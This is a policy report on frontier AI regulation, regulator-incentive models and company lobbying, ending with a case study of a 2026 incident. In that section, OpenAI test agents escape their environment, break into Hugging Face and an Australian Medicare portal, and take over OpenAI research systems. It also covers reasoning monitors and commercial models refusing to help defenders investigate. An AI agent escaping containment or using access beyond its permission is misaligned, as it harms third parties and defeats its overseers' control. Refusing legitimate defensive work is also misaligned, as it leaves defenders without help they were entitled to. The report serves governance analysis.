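In the model, a minimum safety standard backfires when it applies only to downstream companies. Most of the new laws on frontier AI avoid this problem because they bind developers. The table covers rules that, as of December 2026, were in force or had a fixed starting date.

| Law | Whom it binds | Main duties | Largest fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Developers, with the strictest duties for models presumed (above 10²⁵ training operations) or designated to pose systemic risk | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties in August 2025, enforcement on 2 August 2026 |
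| EU AI Act: transparency | Developers and downstream firms | Tell people about certain AI systems and AI-made content | As above | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Mainly downstream firms | Manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight | As above | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 inside regulated products |
| EU ban on sexual images without consent and child abuse material | Anyone who supplies or uses an AI system that makes them | Do not sell or use the system | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | 2 December 2026 |
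| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ training operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Report incidents within 15 days; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers, with thresholds close to California's | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |

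Three other state measures deal with independent checks. Illinois SB 315 will require annual independent audits of developers from 2028. California's SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 covers the enrolment of AI auditors. The two Californian measures focus more on the auditors and verifiers than on the models, so whether they raise safety will depend on who hires the auditors and verifiers and what happens after a bad report.

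The European rules for general-purpose models are the strongest of the group on paper. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, access a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce a risk. The Office can also hire independent evaluators and give them access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that refusing an information request can bring a fine even if the Commission proves no other breach.

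Under Laufer's model, the order in which the European duties take effect is better than the reverse and happens to avoid the worst case. Developers of general-purpose models already have to comply, while the high-risk duties, which fall mostly on firms that build or use AI in areas such as recruitment and credit, start later. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the postponed dates.

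But the two sets of duties cover different dangers. The code of practice does not require developers to assess discrimination, while the high-risk rules cover problems such as unfair rejection of job applicants. From December 2027, a recruitment firm that builds on Heron, the imaginary model from the start of this report, will have to control that kind of error. Heron's developer will have to give the firm technical information, but it will have no comparable duty to make the model fair to applicants. Minimum requirements on biological weapons do not stop the developer from cutting its work on discrimination. The conditions for backfiring could therefore exist in recruitment even though the Act as a whole binds both companies.

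SB 53 also differs from the model in who chooses the floor. In the model the regulator does, but under SB 53 a large developer writes its own safety framework and must then follow it. A company can therefore lower its floor by rewriting the framework. It may also write vaguer promises from the start, since precise ones are easier to break. The law still makes a difference when a company would otherwise quietly ignore its own policy during a race.

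### Are the fines large enough?

For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's sales. In the earlier example, another month of testing would have left Heron's developer $30 million worse off. If a law required that month, the developer would still be $29 million better off skipping it and paying a single $1 million fine, even if it were certain to be caught. The fine would have to exceed $30 million to change its decision.

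The maximum European fine rises with a company's turnover. A developer with €4 billion in turnover could be fined up to €120 million. If running a safety test would lose it €30 million in sales, the developer would gain from skipping the test only if it thought the chance of a full fine was below 25 per cent. The more a developer would gain by skipping a test, the more deterrence depends on whether officials can discover the omission.

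Besides leading to a fine, breaking a law can count against a company in court or drive away customers, and the Commission can keep its model off the European market. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman said at a briefing on 11 September 2026 that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Losing access to Europe would hurt a large developer far more than a fine of $1 million, but the threat only deters companies if they believe the Commission would carry it out.

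### The first months of European enforcement

The AI Office first used its mildest power, the request for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after enforcement began. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later said that the Commission had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models on the market. The Act requires both. The companies replied, and in November the AI Office was still studying the answers, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

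The Commission had already sent more questions on 6 November, asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many times their agents had escaped from tests, which models were involved, and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but these did not give an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

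Any reporting rule is limited because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and a fine for late reporting gives it little reason to look harder. The fine might even discourage searching if the company has to answer to a regulator for each old incident it finds. Anthropic's search of its own transcripts, described earlier, followed OpenAI's disclosure. Requiring such searches at regular intervals would be more useful than shortening the deadline for reports.

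Whether the Act covers these incidents is also disputed. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that some specialists think the Act doesn't apply to the escapes because of this exemption. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules to the testing phase itself, but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the European market.

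If courts accept that reading, developers have a good reason to contain their tests securely, because these rules don't apply to tests that stay contained. But the reading does little about dangerous experiments that happen not to escape. The companies could also challenge it, and a court might take years to decide.

It is also unclear what providers of general-purpose models must report. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" in terms of AI systems, meaning finished products with a use, and legislators did not adapt the definition when they added the rules for general-purpose models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains this gap, which matters most for incidents that happen before any product exists.

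Punto Informatico calls the Commission's October action an investigation. The other reports describe only requests for information, and in November Virkkunen spoke of investigations as a possible next step. At the time of Hardwareluxx's October report, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction. The first months therefore show that the AI Office can get answers from developers, but they give little evidence of whether it will punish one.

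### Have companies changed what they do?

A rule can lead a company to publish a framework, file a report and hire lawyers without changing how it trains or tests a model. Showing that the rule did more requires evidence of a practice the company would not have adopted without it. Very little public evidence shows this.

Incident reporting is perhaps the best case for safety rules. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, which it might otherwise have kept from the regulator. LawAI contrasts this with American state laws, which recent assessments suggest may be ill-equipped for similar events. But OpenAI also told the public, so it might have told the AI Office without any duty to do so. Because of the gap in the definition, the Act may not have clearly required a report. If it didn't, OpenAI either chose to be cautious because a regulator was watching or would have reported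 anyway, and we can't tell which from its behaviour.

The European Commission claims a broader influence. In its questions and answers about enforcement, it says that the AI Office held technical discussions with developers in the year before the office's powers began, to improve how developers assess and reduce risks. This describes only the aim of the discussions. A list of tests that developers added or safeguards they strengthened afterwards would be better evidence, and the Commission also has an interest in appearing effective.

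OpenAI changed its practices in the summer of 2026, within weeks of 2 August, when European enforcement began. But the Hugging Face breach and Astra's test results gave it strong reasons to do so regardless of the law. Simply comparing the company's behaviour before and after enforcement began would therefore make the law seem responsible for changes that the breach probably caused.

The code of practice raises a similar difficulty, since several signatories already had the safety frameworks it requires. It would be more revealing to compare how companies respond to duties they had not already accepted, such as using outside experts. If a developer that had tested its models only internally began hiring outside evaluators after August 2025, and a comparable developer not covered by the law did not, the law would be a likely cause. The replies to the Commission's questions may contain much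 of this information, and a published summary would let others check it without revealing trade secrets.

California's law is harder to assess from outside because most of what companies report under it stays confidential. Outsiders can see whether a developer has published a framework, but not whether the framework changed any of the developer's decisions.

In a *Wall Street Journal* article, according to notes by aritang, the economist Roland Fryer argues that downstream firms responded to an Illinois ban on discriminatory AI in recruitment by abandoning hiring algorithms that had outperformed human judgement. If he is right, the ban may have increased discrimination. The notes give no figures, and to judge the claim we would need to know how the algorithms and the people who replaced them each treated different groups. The mechanism is still believable. In Laufer's model, a company can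 also leave the market when a rule makes its product unprofitable, though the model doesn't cover what customers use instead.

The newest European rule, a ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes, took effect on 2 December. The same day, the Commission used a separate law on online platforms to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about how they prevented apps that make such images from spreading, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). These apps' makers may be small and hard to trace, so pressure on a few large distributors could achieve more than fining the makers. Counting the banned apps in the stores before and after December would give unusually direct evidence of whether the rule changed anything beyond paperwork.

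### Costs and conflicting laws

Fryer also objects to current AI rules in general because he thinks the EU AI Act, the RAISE Act and an Illinois disclosure law impose the same paperwork on everyone without revealing which companies are dangerous. A careful developer and a careless one can both produce a well-written framework, so the careful one gains nothing from being careful.

Fryer's alternative is mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set rules so that people reveal what they know through their choices. For example, a regulator could let companies choose between a strict inspection that costs 5 and no inspection but a fine of 50 if their product causes harm. A company that knows its risk is 1 per cent expects to pay 0.5 in fines, so it declines the inspection. A company that knows its risk is 20 per cent expects to pay 10, so it accepts the inspection. The regulator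 learns which company is riskier without measuring either risk.

This works less well for the worst dangers. A company may not know its own risk, and a catastrophe could leave it unable to pay the fine. A regulator would also be unwise to exempt the companies most confident about a risk nobody can yet measure. Reports and inspections remain useful for those dangers. The objection is better read as a reason to ask companies for evidence that a careless one would struggle to produce, such as results an outsider has repeated.

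The burden of compliance depends on which firm bears it. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for large developers, which can afford to write a framework and answer a regulator's questions, but high-risk duties can fall on much smaller downstream firms. In the first example above, a strict floor on the downstream firm alone eliminated its profit, while adding a matching floor on the developer restored it. Regulating the developer as well can therefore reduce the burden on the smaller firm.

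That reply has limits, even within the model. If the regulator always sets the developer's floor at half the final level, both companies earn at least as much as they would without rules until required safety reaches three times the unregulated level. Beyond that they earn less than they would without rules, and above four times the unregulated level they abandon the product. In reality, nobody knows where a given industry stands on that scale. A regulator could start with a moderate requirement for both kinds of company and raise it if few of them left.

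Critics also object to the number of laws. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150. A company operating nationally needs expensive legal work just to find out which laws apply to it.

The bills conflict less than their total number suggests. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that they cover topics as different as deepfakes, biased decision systems and AI that escapes control. Few concern the training of frontier models. Where two laws cover the same subject, a company can often satisfy both by following the stricter one. A developer that reports every incident within New York's 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline, if both states count the same events as incidents.

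Jurisdictions may define reportable incidents differently, which creates work for developers that is harder to avoid. If an AI model escaped from a test, the EU's AI Office might be interested because the escape affected a European company, while a Californian definition might exclude it because nobody was hurt. The developer has to assess the same event under each definition, often within days and before it knows what happened. Legislators could reduce this work by agreeing on a common reporting form and a shared list of reportable events, while each state kept its own penalties.

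Companies would prefer a single national law, and the federal government has urged Congress to pass one and tried to override state rules, as a Hoover Institution paper describes. A national law would remove much of the duplication, and it would raise safety in states that now have no rules if Congress set its requirements near those of the strictest state. If Congress replaced the state laws with a weaker duty, developers in California would have to meet a lower minimum standard than they do now.

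## What makes governments strict or lenient?

A national law could be stricter or weaker than the state laws it replaced, depending on what the people who write and enforce it stand to gain. Most of the models described so far treat the regulator as little more than a penalty that developers face. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) modelled regulators with their own interests and worked out when they would benefit from enforcing a rule.

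### A regulator with nothing to gain

The model includes users, developers and regulators. A user adopts an AI system or refuses it. A developer builds the system safely, at extra cost, or unsafely. A regulator enforces the rules, also at a cost, or doesn't. Members of each group tend to copy peers with higher payoffs, so those peers' choices spread. The table gives the payoffs when a user adopts the system, using numbers from the paper's simulations with low enforcement costs. In the table, ε is the share of the normal benefit that an unsafe system still provides, and it is negative if the system does more harm than good.

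| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Does not enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | 4ε | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Does not enforce | 4ε | 4 | 4 |

Whatever the developer does, the regulator is better off not enforcing. Its funding depends on people using AI, and they decide without knowing how well it does its job. A heavier fine doesn't help, because the developer pays it and the regulator gains nothing from it. In general, the regulator's gain from enforcing is

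−c − x(1 − y)v,

where c is the cost of enforcement, v is the cost of punishing an unsafe developer, x is the share of users who adopt AI and y is the share of developers who build safely. This is always negative, so enforcement disappears. Safe developers then pay 0.5 for nothing, and safe development disappears too. If unsafe AI is still worth something to users, they adopt it anyway. If it harms them, they end up refusing all AI.

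A government could pay regulators a bonus, b, for each unsafe developer they catch. The gain from enforcing then becomes −c + x(1 − y)(b − v). With a bonus of 2 and every user adopting, regulators gain from enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Developers gain from being safe only while more than a third of regulators enforce. This can create a cycle in which enforcement makes developers behave, regulators stop enforcing because few offenders are left to catch, and unsafe products return.

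Users can break the cycle if they see each regulator's record and adopt AI only where the regulator enforces the rules. A regulator that stops enforcing then saves 0.5 but loses its funding of 4, even if every developer is already safe. This remedy fails when enforcement costs more than the funding the regulator receives from adoption. If enforcement costs 5, a regulator overseeing only safe developers loses 1 by enforcing. Users who insist on good regulation may then go without AI, including unsafe systems that would still have been of some use to them.

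Alalawi and colleagues did not test the model on real regulators, and it assumes users have a lot of power. A hospital can refuse a diagnostic system that no competent regulator has checked, but someone whose bank fails after an AI-assisted cyberattack may have had no AI product to refuse. The model's lesson about cost applies more widely. Governments should build their own capacity to assess AI models, because regulators will do less testing if they find it too expensive.

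### Journalists as watchdogs

Few users know how well a regulator works. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, therefore added a fourth group, journalists and other commentators who advise users whether to adopt a system. A commentator can pay to investigate or simply guess. Good advice improves the commentator's reputation and bad advice damages it. Investigating pays when its cost is below

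share of users who listen × chance that a guess is wrong × (reward for being right + loss from being wrong).

An investigation is worth paying for only if it costs less than 1, assuming that everyone listens, half of all guesses are wrong, and the reward and the loss are both 1. If it costs 5, the reward and the loss must add up to more than 10.

When commentators always investigate developers, nobody uses unsafe products, so developers build safely even without enforcement by regulators. When commentators investigate regulators instead, enforcement is still necessary. It usually persists, but it can fail if it is very expensive and users get some benefit even from unsafe AI.

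Investigating developers thus looks like the cheaper solution, but this assumes that journalists can find out what developers do. Much of the important conduct concerns internal models, where an investigation may be very expensive or depend on a leak. The model also leaves out the benefit of journalism to regulators, who read it. The European Commission learned of some of the 2026 test escapes from the press.

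Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had language models play the three original roles of user, developer and regulator. In single-round games, users' conditional trust made GPT-4o's players more trusting and compliant, as the theory predicts when enforcement is cheap. With Mistral Large, conditional trust led users to refuse AI and developers and regulators to cut corners, even when enforcement was cheap. In ten-round games without conditional trust, GPT-4o's developers and regulators became less cooperative, while Mistral Large's players became less cooperative at first and then recovered. When Balabanova and colleagues ran their four-player version with the same two models, most regulators chose not to enforce.

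If a result reverses when researchers switch language models, it is weak evidence about governments. It is more relevant to officials who might use such a model to help draft rules, because their choice of model could affect the advice they get.

### How companies influence the rules

In these models, regulators are lenient because enforcement costs them more than it brings in. Companies can also make them lenient through regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve the regulated firms rather than the public. Capture can produce weak rules, or strict rules that mainly hurt competitors.

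Of the ways developers can influence governments, expertise is probably the hardest to remove, because developers hold most of the skills and computing power needed to test frontier models. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, measure how far AI is speeding up its own development. CAISI would work out the method with developers and outside researchers, and developers would supply measurements.

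In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on the proposal, Khan (2026) warns that whoever defines this measure decides what counts as dangerous, so a law that looks neutral could rest on benchmarks that suit the industry. Khan accepts that CAISI needs some help from companies, but wants the agency to publish its methods, have independent experts validate them and keep the final say over the text.

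Companies also offer legislators finished proposals. OpenAI published its plan the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. Around the same time, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, a federal bill on frontier AI. A legislator without technical staff may start from a company's text and debate only the details, without changing which topics it covers. Khan notes that OpenAI's plan defines safety as preventing catastrophes and leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs.

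Campaign money can affect a vote without changing anyone's mind about AI. A legislator who expects a well-funded opponent at the next election may drop a bill, and the public record will not show why.

Governments can also become more lenient when staff move between companies and government. OpenAI wants CAISI to hire quickly, pay competitively and bring in experienced researchers for temporary "tours of duty". Some movement is unavoidable because few people outside the leading developers have the necessary experience, and the UK AI Security Institute benefited from hiring people who had worked at them. But an official who expects to return to a developer has a reason not to offend it. Khan points out that OpenAI's plan omits the usual precautions, such as a waiting period before moving between government and industry and a ban on handling a former employer's case.

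Companies can also offer safety technology as a reason to delay regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) quotes Amodei's 2024 argument that the immaturity of AI testing was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In 2023, OpenAI had urged the US government to focus on developing such tests. Yew and Judge argue that this directs officials towards voluntary standards and makes companies the technical authority. They also describe developers using the release of open models to seek exemptions from rules.

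Yew and Judge do not claim that these technologies fail to protect people. The statements they quote don't prove bad faith either, because the tests were immature, and a sincere company and a stalling one could both have made the same statements. A company's later conduct is more revealing, since one that was waiting for better tests should accept binding rules once those tests exist.

California's SB 53 is a more direct example of lobbying, since legislators weakened its independent checks to satisfy the bill's opponents.

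### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

A visible threat to national security persuaded the US administration to act on AI in 2026, but only through a voluntary scheme. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the White House had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and trying to override state safety laws. Its tone changed after April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber abilities. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a classified process for deciding which models are dangerous enough to cover. Developers of those models may give the government access before release but don't have to, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

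The administration put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of evaluating the risks, while OpenAI wanted CAISI to do it, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). An intelligence agency like the NSA knows more about cyberattacks and may be harder for companies to influence. A civilian body like CAISI can publish more of its results, and in Alalawi's model users can reward good regulation only if they can see it.

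OpenAI published its plan for a federal law on 2 June, and Anthropic followed eight days later with its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026). The table's details of Anthropic's plan come mainly from The Decoder's article *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

| Question | OpenAI's plan | Anthropic's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Developers of the most capable models; exact threshold left open | Developers that train with more than 10²⁵ operations and have either over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in yearly AI research spending |
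| Who tests the models? | CAISI, before public release, once it has the capacity | Qualified third parties |
| Can the government stop a release? | No; CAISI only recommends safeguards | Yes; an agency can block or withdraw a model |
| Who checks the company? | An independent auditor that the company hires each year | At least one evaluator with no financial ties, under a system that rates and assigns evaluators |
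| What happens to state laws? | Congress overrides those on the same frontier risks once the federal system is in place | Congress overrides them only with a federal law at least as strict |

Both plans would mainly burden large developers. Anthropic's computing threshold is a tenth of California's, but its financial conditions exempt most small companies. The research spending test would cover a wealthy developer that has no product yet.

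The main difference is the power to stop a release. In Alalawi's model, a developer builds safely only if the expected penalty exceeds the cost of safety. OpenAI's plan would penalise companies that failed to report properly and would preserve liability for severe harm. But a developer could still release a system against CAISI's advice, as long as it published the findings and its response, so the pressure before any harm occurred would come mostly from customers and public opinion. One clause adds to that pressure by barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation, which would make the government act as the discerning user in Alalawi's model.

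Khan finds OpenAI's deadline rule especially weak. If CAISI cannot finish its evaluation in time, the developer may release the model without penalty, so the public is least protected when CAISI is busiest. The Great American AI Act implies funding of about $100 million a year, but Khan thinks expert staff would be the scarcest resource. Khan suggests a limited extension when CAISI runs late. This would prevent automatic release while still addressing OpenAI's reasonable concern that a slow agency without a deadline could hold back useful products indefinitely.

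Several obligations in OpenAI's plan depend on the term "severe risk", which the plan doesn't define. Khan compares this with a 2022 American law on reporting cyber incidents, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. Another problem is that each company would choose and pay its own auditor. Khan argues that the country has only about five frontier developers, so government staff could assess them directly, and the plan gives no reason for using private assessors instead. Anthropic's system for assigning evaluators would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient one, but its plan also depends on a supply of qualified evaluators.

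Both companies would accept a national law, but they disagree about when it should replace state laws. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that the states are already moving towards a common baseline on which a national standard can build. Khan worries about timing, because Congress can cancel state laws in a day but CAISI would need years to develop tests and train assessors. If the same statute cancelled state laws and started CAISI's work, California's rules would disappear long before their replacement worked.

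Anthropic asked Congress on 10 June not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Reuters, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, 2026). Anthropic also proposes in its framework that complying with federal law should not protect a company from liability under state law. Bullock considers the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides so many state laws. Congress could avoid a gap in regulation by keeping each state duty in force until its federal equivalent is working.

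According to The Decoder, Anthropic admits that its plan's ideas for helping society withstand a loss of control over AI are far less developed than those on biological and cyber threats. Under the plan, the power to block models also depends on an agency deciding what risk is unacceptable, which would give companies a strong reason to influence that agency.

### Safety or self-protection?

Critics such as Mistral, a French developer, say that established companies want rules that protect them from competition. Defenders answer that the proposed rules would restrict the companies proposing them more than anyone else. Both can be true. If every covered developer spent $20 million a year on compliance, that would be 4 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million and 0.05 per cent for one with sales of $40 billion. The larger company probably runs many of the required tests already.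 Khan compares the requirements in OpenAI's plan to a tollbooth that start-ups reach when they enter the frontier market. But exempting new entrants entirely would let a small company release a model as dangerous as a large company's. Smaller developers also have a commercial interest in weaker rules.

We can't observe a company's motives, but we can compare the rules it supports with what each motive would predict. We would expect a company seeking protection from competition to favour duties it already meets and oppose helping smaller firms with compliance costs. We would expect a company seeking safety to support giving regulators the power to stop its own products, accept exemptions for companies whose models pose little danger, and ask for the same things in private as in public. Legislators could test this by publishing the amendments each company requests. Once a law is in force, they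 could also check whether new developers still enter the market and whether compliance costs fall mostly on them.

*Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, from The Next Web, reports that Anthropic supports a government power to block models and penalties tied to global revenue. On this test, that support is evidence against pure self-protection. It isn't conclusive, because a proposal doesn't bind the company until it becomes law, and a reputation for safety may attract customers and investors. Anthropic had filed draft papers for its share listing earlier that month.

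OpenAI's plan would leave release decisions with the company, which fits the critics' view better. But it would also make testing compulsory, while the White House had asked only for voluntary access. Both plans are weaker evidence than how each company lobbies when a legislator tries to remove a costly clause from a bill.

### Rivalry between governments

Governments also compete with one another. Alalawi and colleagues suggest extending their model to several regulatory blocs, where developers could move to more lenient ones and regulators could copy whichever bloc seemed most successful. Copying would spread leniency if governments measure success by investment, but it could spread strictness if a strict bloc gained more users because they trusted its products.

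The Trump administration has refused to slow AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic both treat an American lead as part of safety in their proposals. OpenAI wants stronger export controls on advanced chips and calls leadership in computing "a frontier safety strategy". According to The Decoder, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants democracies to share supply chains with each other and deny them to adversaries.

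A country with a larger lead can take more precautions without falling behind, but trying to hold a rival back may make the two more hostile. In Armstrong's race model, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. If export controls widened a lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.375. Nobody has measured these quantities for the United States and China, so the example shows only that a larger lead does not always make the leader safer.

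The two countries announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026. The dialogue doesn't commit either government to slowing down, but it could help them find out whether a slowdown would be possible. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can pace themselves only if each notices soon enough when the other speeds up. Governments also have difficulty noticing this, because the most advanced models may stay inside a company or a state laboratory for months.

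Common measurements would help. OpenAI warns that without them, uncertainty about self-improving AI could intensify competition between developers. It suggests that the network of government AI institutes develop shared methods and, over time, ways to check whether countries are carrying out agreed safeguards. The proposal mainly concerns cooperation between democracies. China and the United States would probably find it easier to exchange accident reports than to let each other inspect training runs, but accident reports would do little to reveal whether either country was secretly speeding up its AI development.

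## What follows when an AI system causes a serious incident?

An accident report helps only if someone notices the accident and tells the people who can act on it. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They did little lasting damage, but the breach led to months of decisions by companies, investigators and governments. OpenAI has published enough about the incident to show where information stopped being passed on.

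### From the breach to the courtroom

Most of the dates up to 26 August come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The table counts days from 11 July, when the agents got into Hugging Face's servers.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days from the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents first reach the internet without permission; an OpenAI team notices signs of this in late May | −46 |
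| 5 July | OpenAI investigates an outage that the agents caused, then resumes testing | −6 |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by AI agents | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that the agents were its own | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly | 10 |
| 29 July | OpenAI announces an outside investigation | 18 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | 38 |
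| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their findings | 46 |
| By 11 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry | 62 |
| About 30 September | California serves OpenAI with a subpoena; a federal official confirms a wider inquiry | 81 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 128 |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs how OpenAI discovered that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. After Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted the company without suspecting its own involvement. It contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July, because an internal investigation had found Hugging Face login details that needed to be cancelled. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI had begun investigating its own agents only the day before, and it connected them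 to the attack largely by luck.

The breach clearly led to some of the later steps. OpenAI commissioned the outside investigation because of the breach, and Hawley's inquiry directly concerns it, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that fifteen states had also demanded answers from the company. The training pause probably has two causes, since OpenAI attributes the safeguards it installed at the time to both the breach and Astra's abilities.

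Most of the inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, came afterwards. An official confirmed it to Reuters on 30 September, but Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, carried out the outside investigation. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), they produced 91 pages, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the early signs in May and June and the days after 13 July, when agents took over part of OpenAI's own research systems.

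Mother Jones adds that the three investigators had six days on site and gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. The public therefore knows about the missed warnings largely from OpenAI. The company's own report shows that it failed to act on several signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted.

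### What California wants from OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his investigation in September. He then served an investigative subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and the lawsuit came about seven weeks later. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes its two claims. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting agents into other people's systems. He also alleges that the testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that affects a whole community. Both claims rest on general laws that were not written with AI in mind.

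Part of the California Attorney General's argument in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) is that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. OpenAI told reporters that California's lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major developer has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

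Much may depend on whether OpenAI should have expected the breach. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI says that it had tested the isolated environment and that the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. But agents had already reached the internet in May, and some OpenAI staff knew it, so OpenAI had good reason to expect another escape, even if it couldn't predict the route.

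The fines alone would matter little. Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two OpenAI entities he names would owe $400,000 between them. The court could count violations so that the total is far larger. Bonta is also asking it to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take away any profits from the conduct.

California sued OpenAI despite having financial reasons not to. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites a finding that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. This money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The lawsuit is some evidence against the idea that governments always go easy on industries they depend on.

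### What each delay prevented

The longest delay in the Hugging Face case happened inside OpenAI. The people who dealt with the July outage didn't understand the significance of what another team had seen in late May. They repaired the system that had failed, and testing restarted within days. If they had understood, they could have kept testing paused, and the agents would probably never have reached Hugging Face.

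OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI has since improved its monitors using what it learned from the breach, so the estimate benefits from hindsight. Still, the company was already monitoring many training runs this way, but not these tests.

After the attack, Hugging Face had to investigate without knowing whose agents were responsible. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety restrictions stopped them from examining the attack, so it switched to an open model, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its programme for vetted defenders only after discovering its own role (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also lost time, since it searched its own test records only after OpenAI's disclosure.

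Unlike Hugging Face, which knew that someone had attacked it, the Australian government was unaware that an OpenAI agent had gained access in June to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September. Depending on the exact dates, the government went 72 to 101 days without knowing, and OpenAI knew for 10 to 40 of them.

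Until August, nobody could fix the weakness, and other intruders could have used it. From then until 10 September, OpenAI could investigate, but the government couldn't check its own records, work out whether anyone's information was at risk or warn other agencies with similar portals. Many organisations delete detailed logs after a few weeks or months, so evidence can be gone by the time a late warning arrives.

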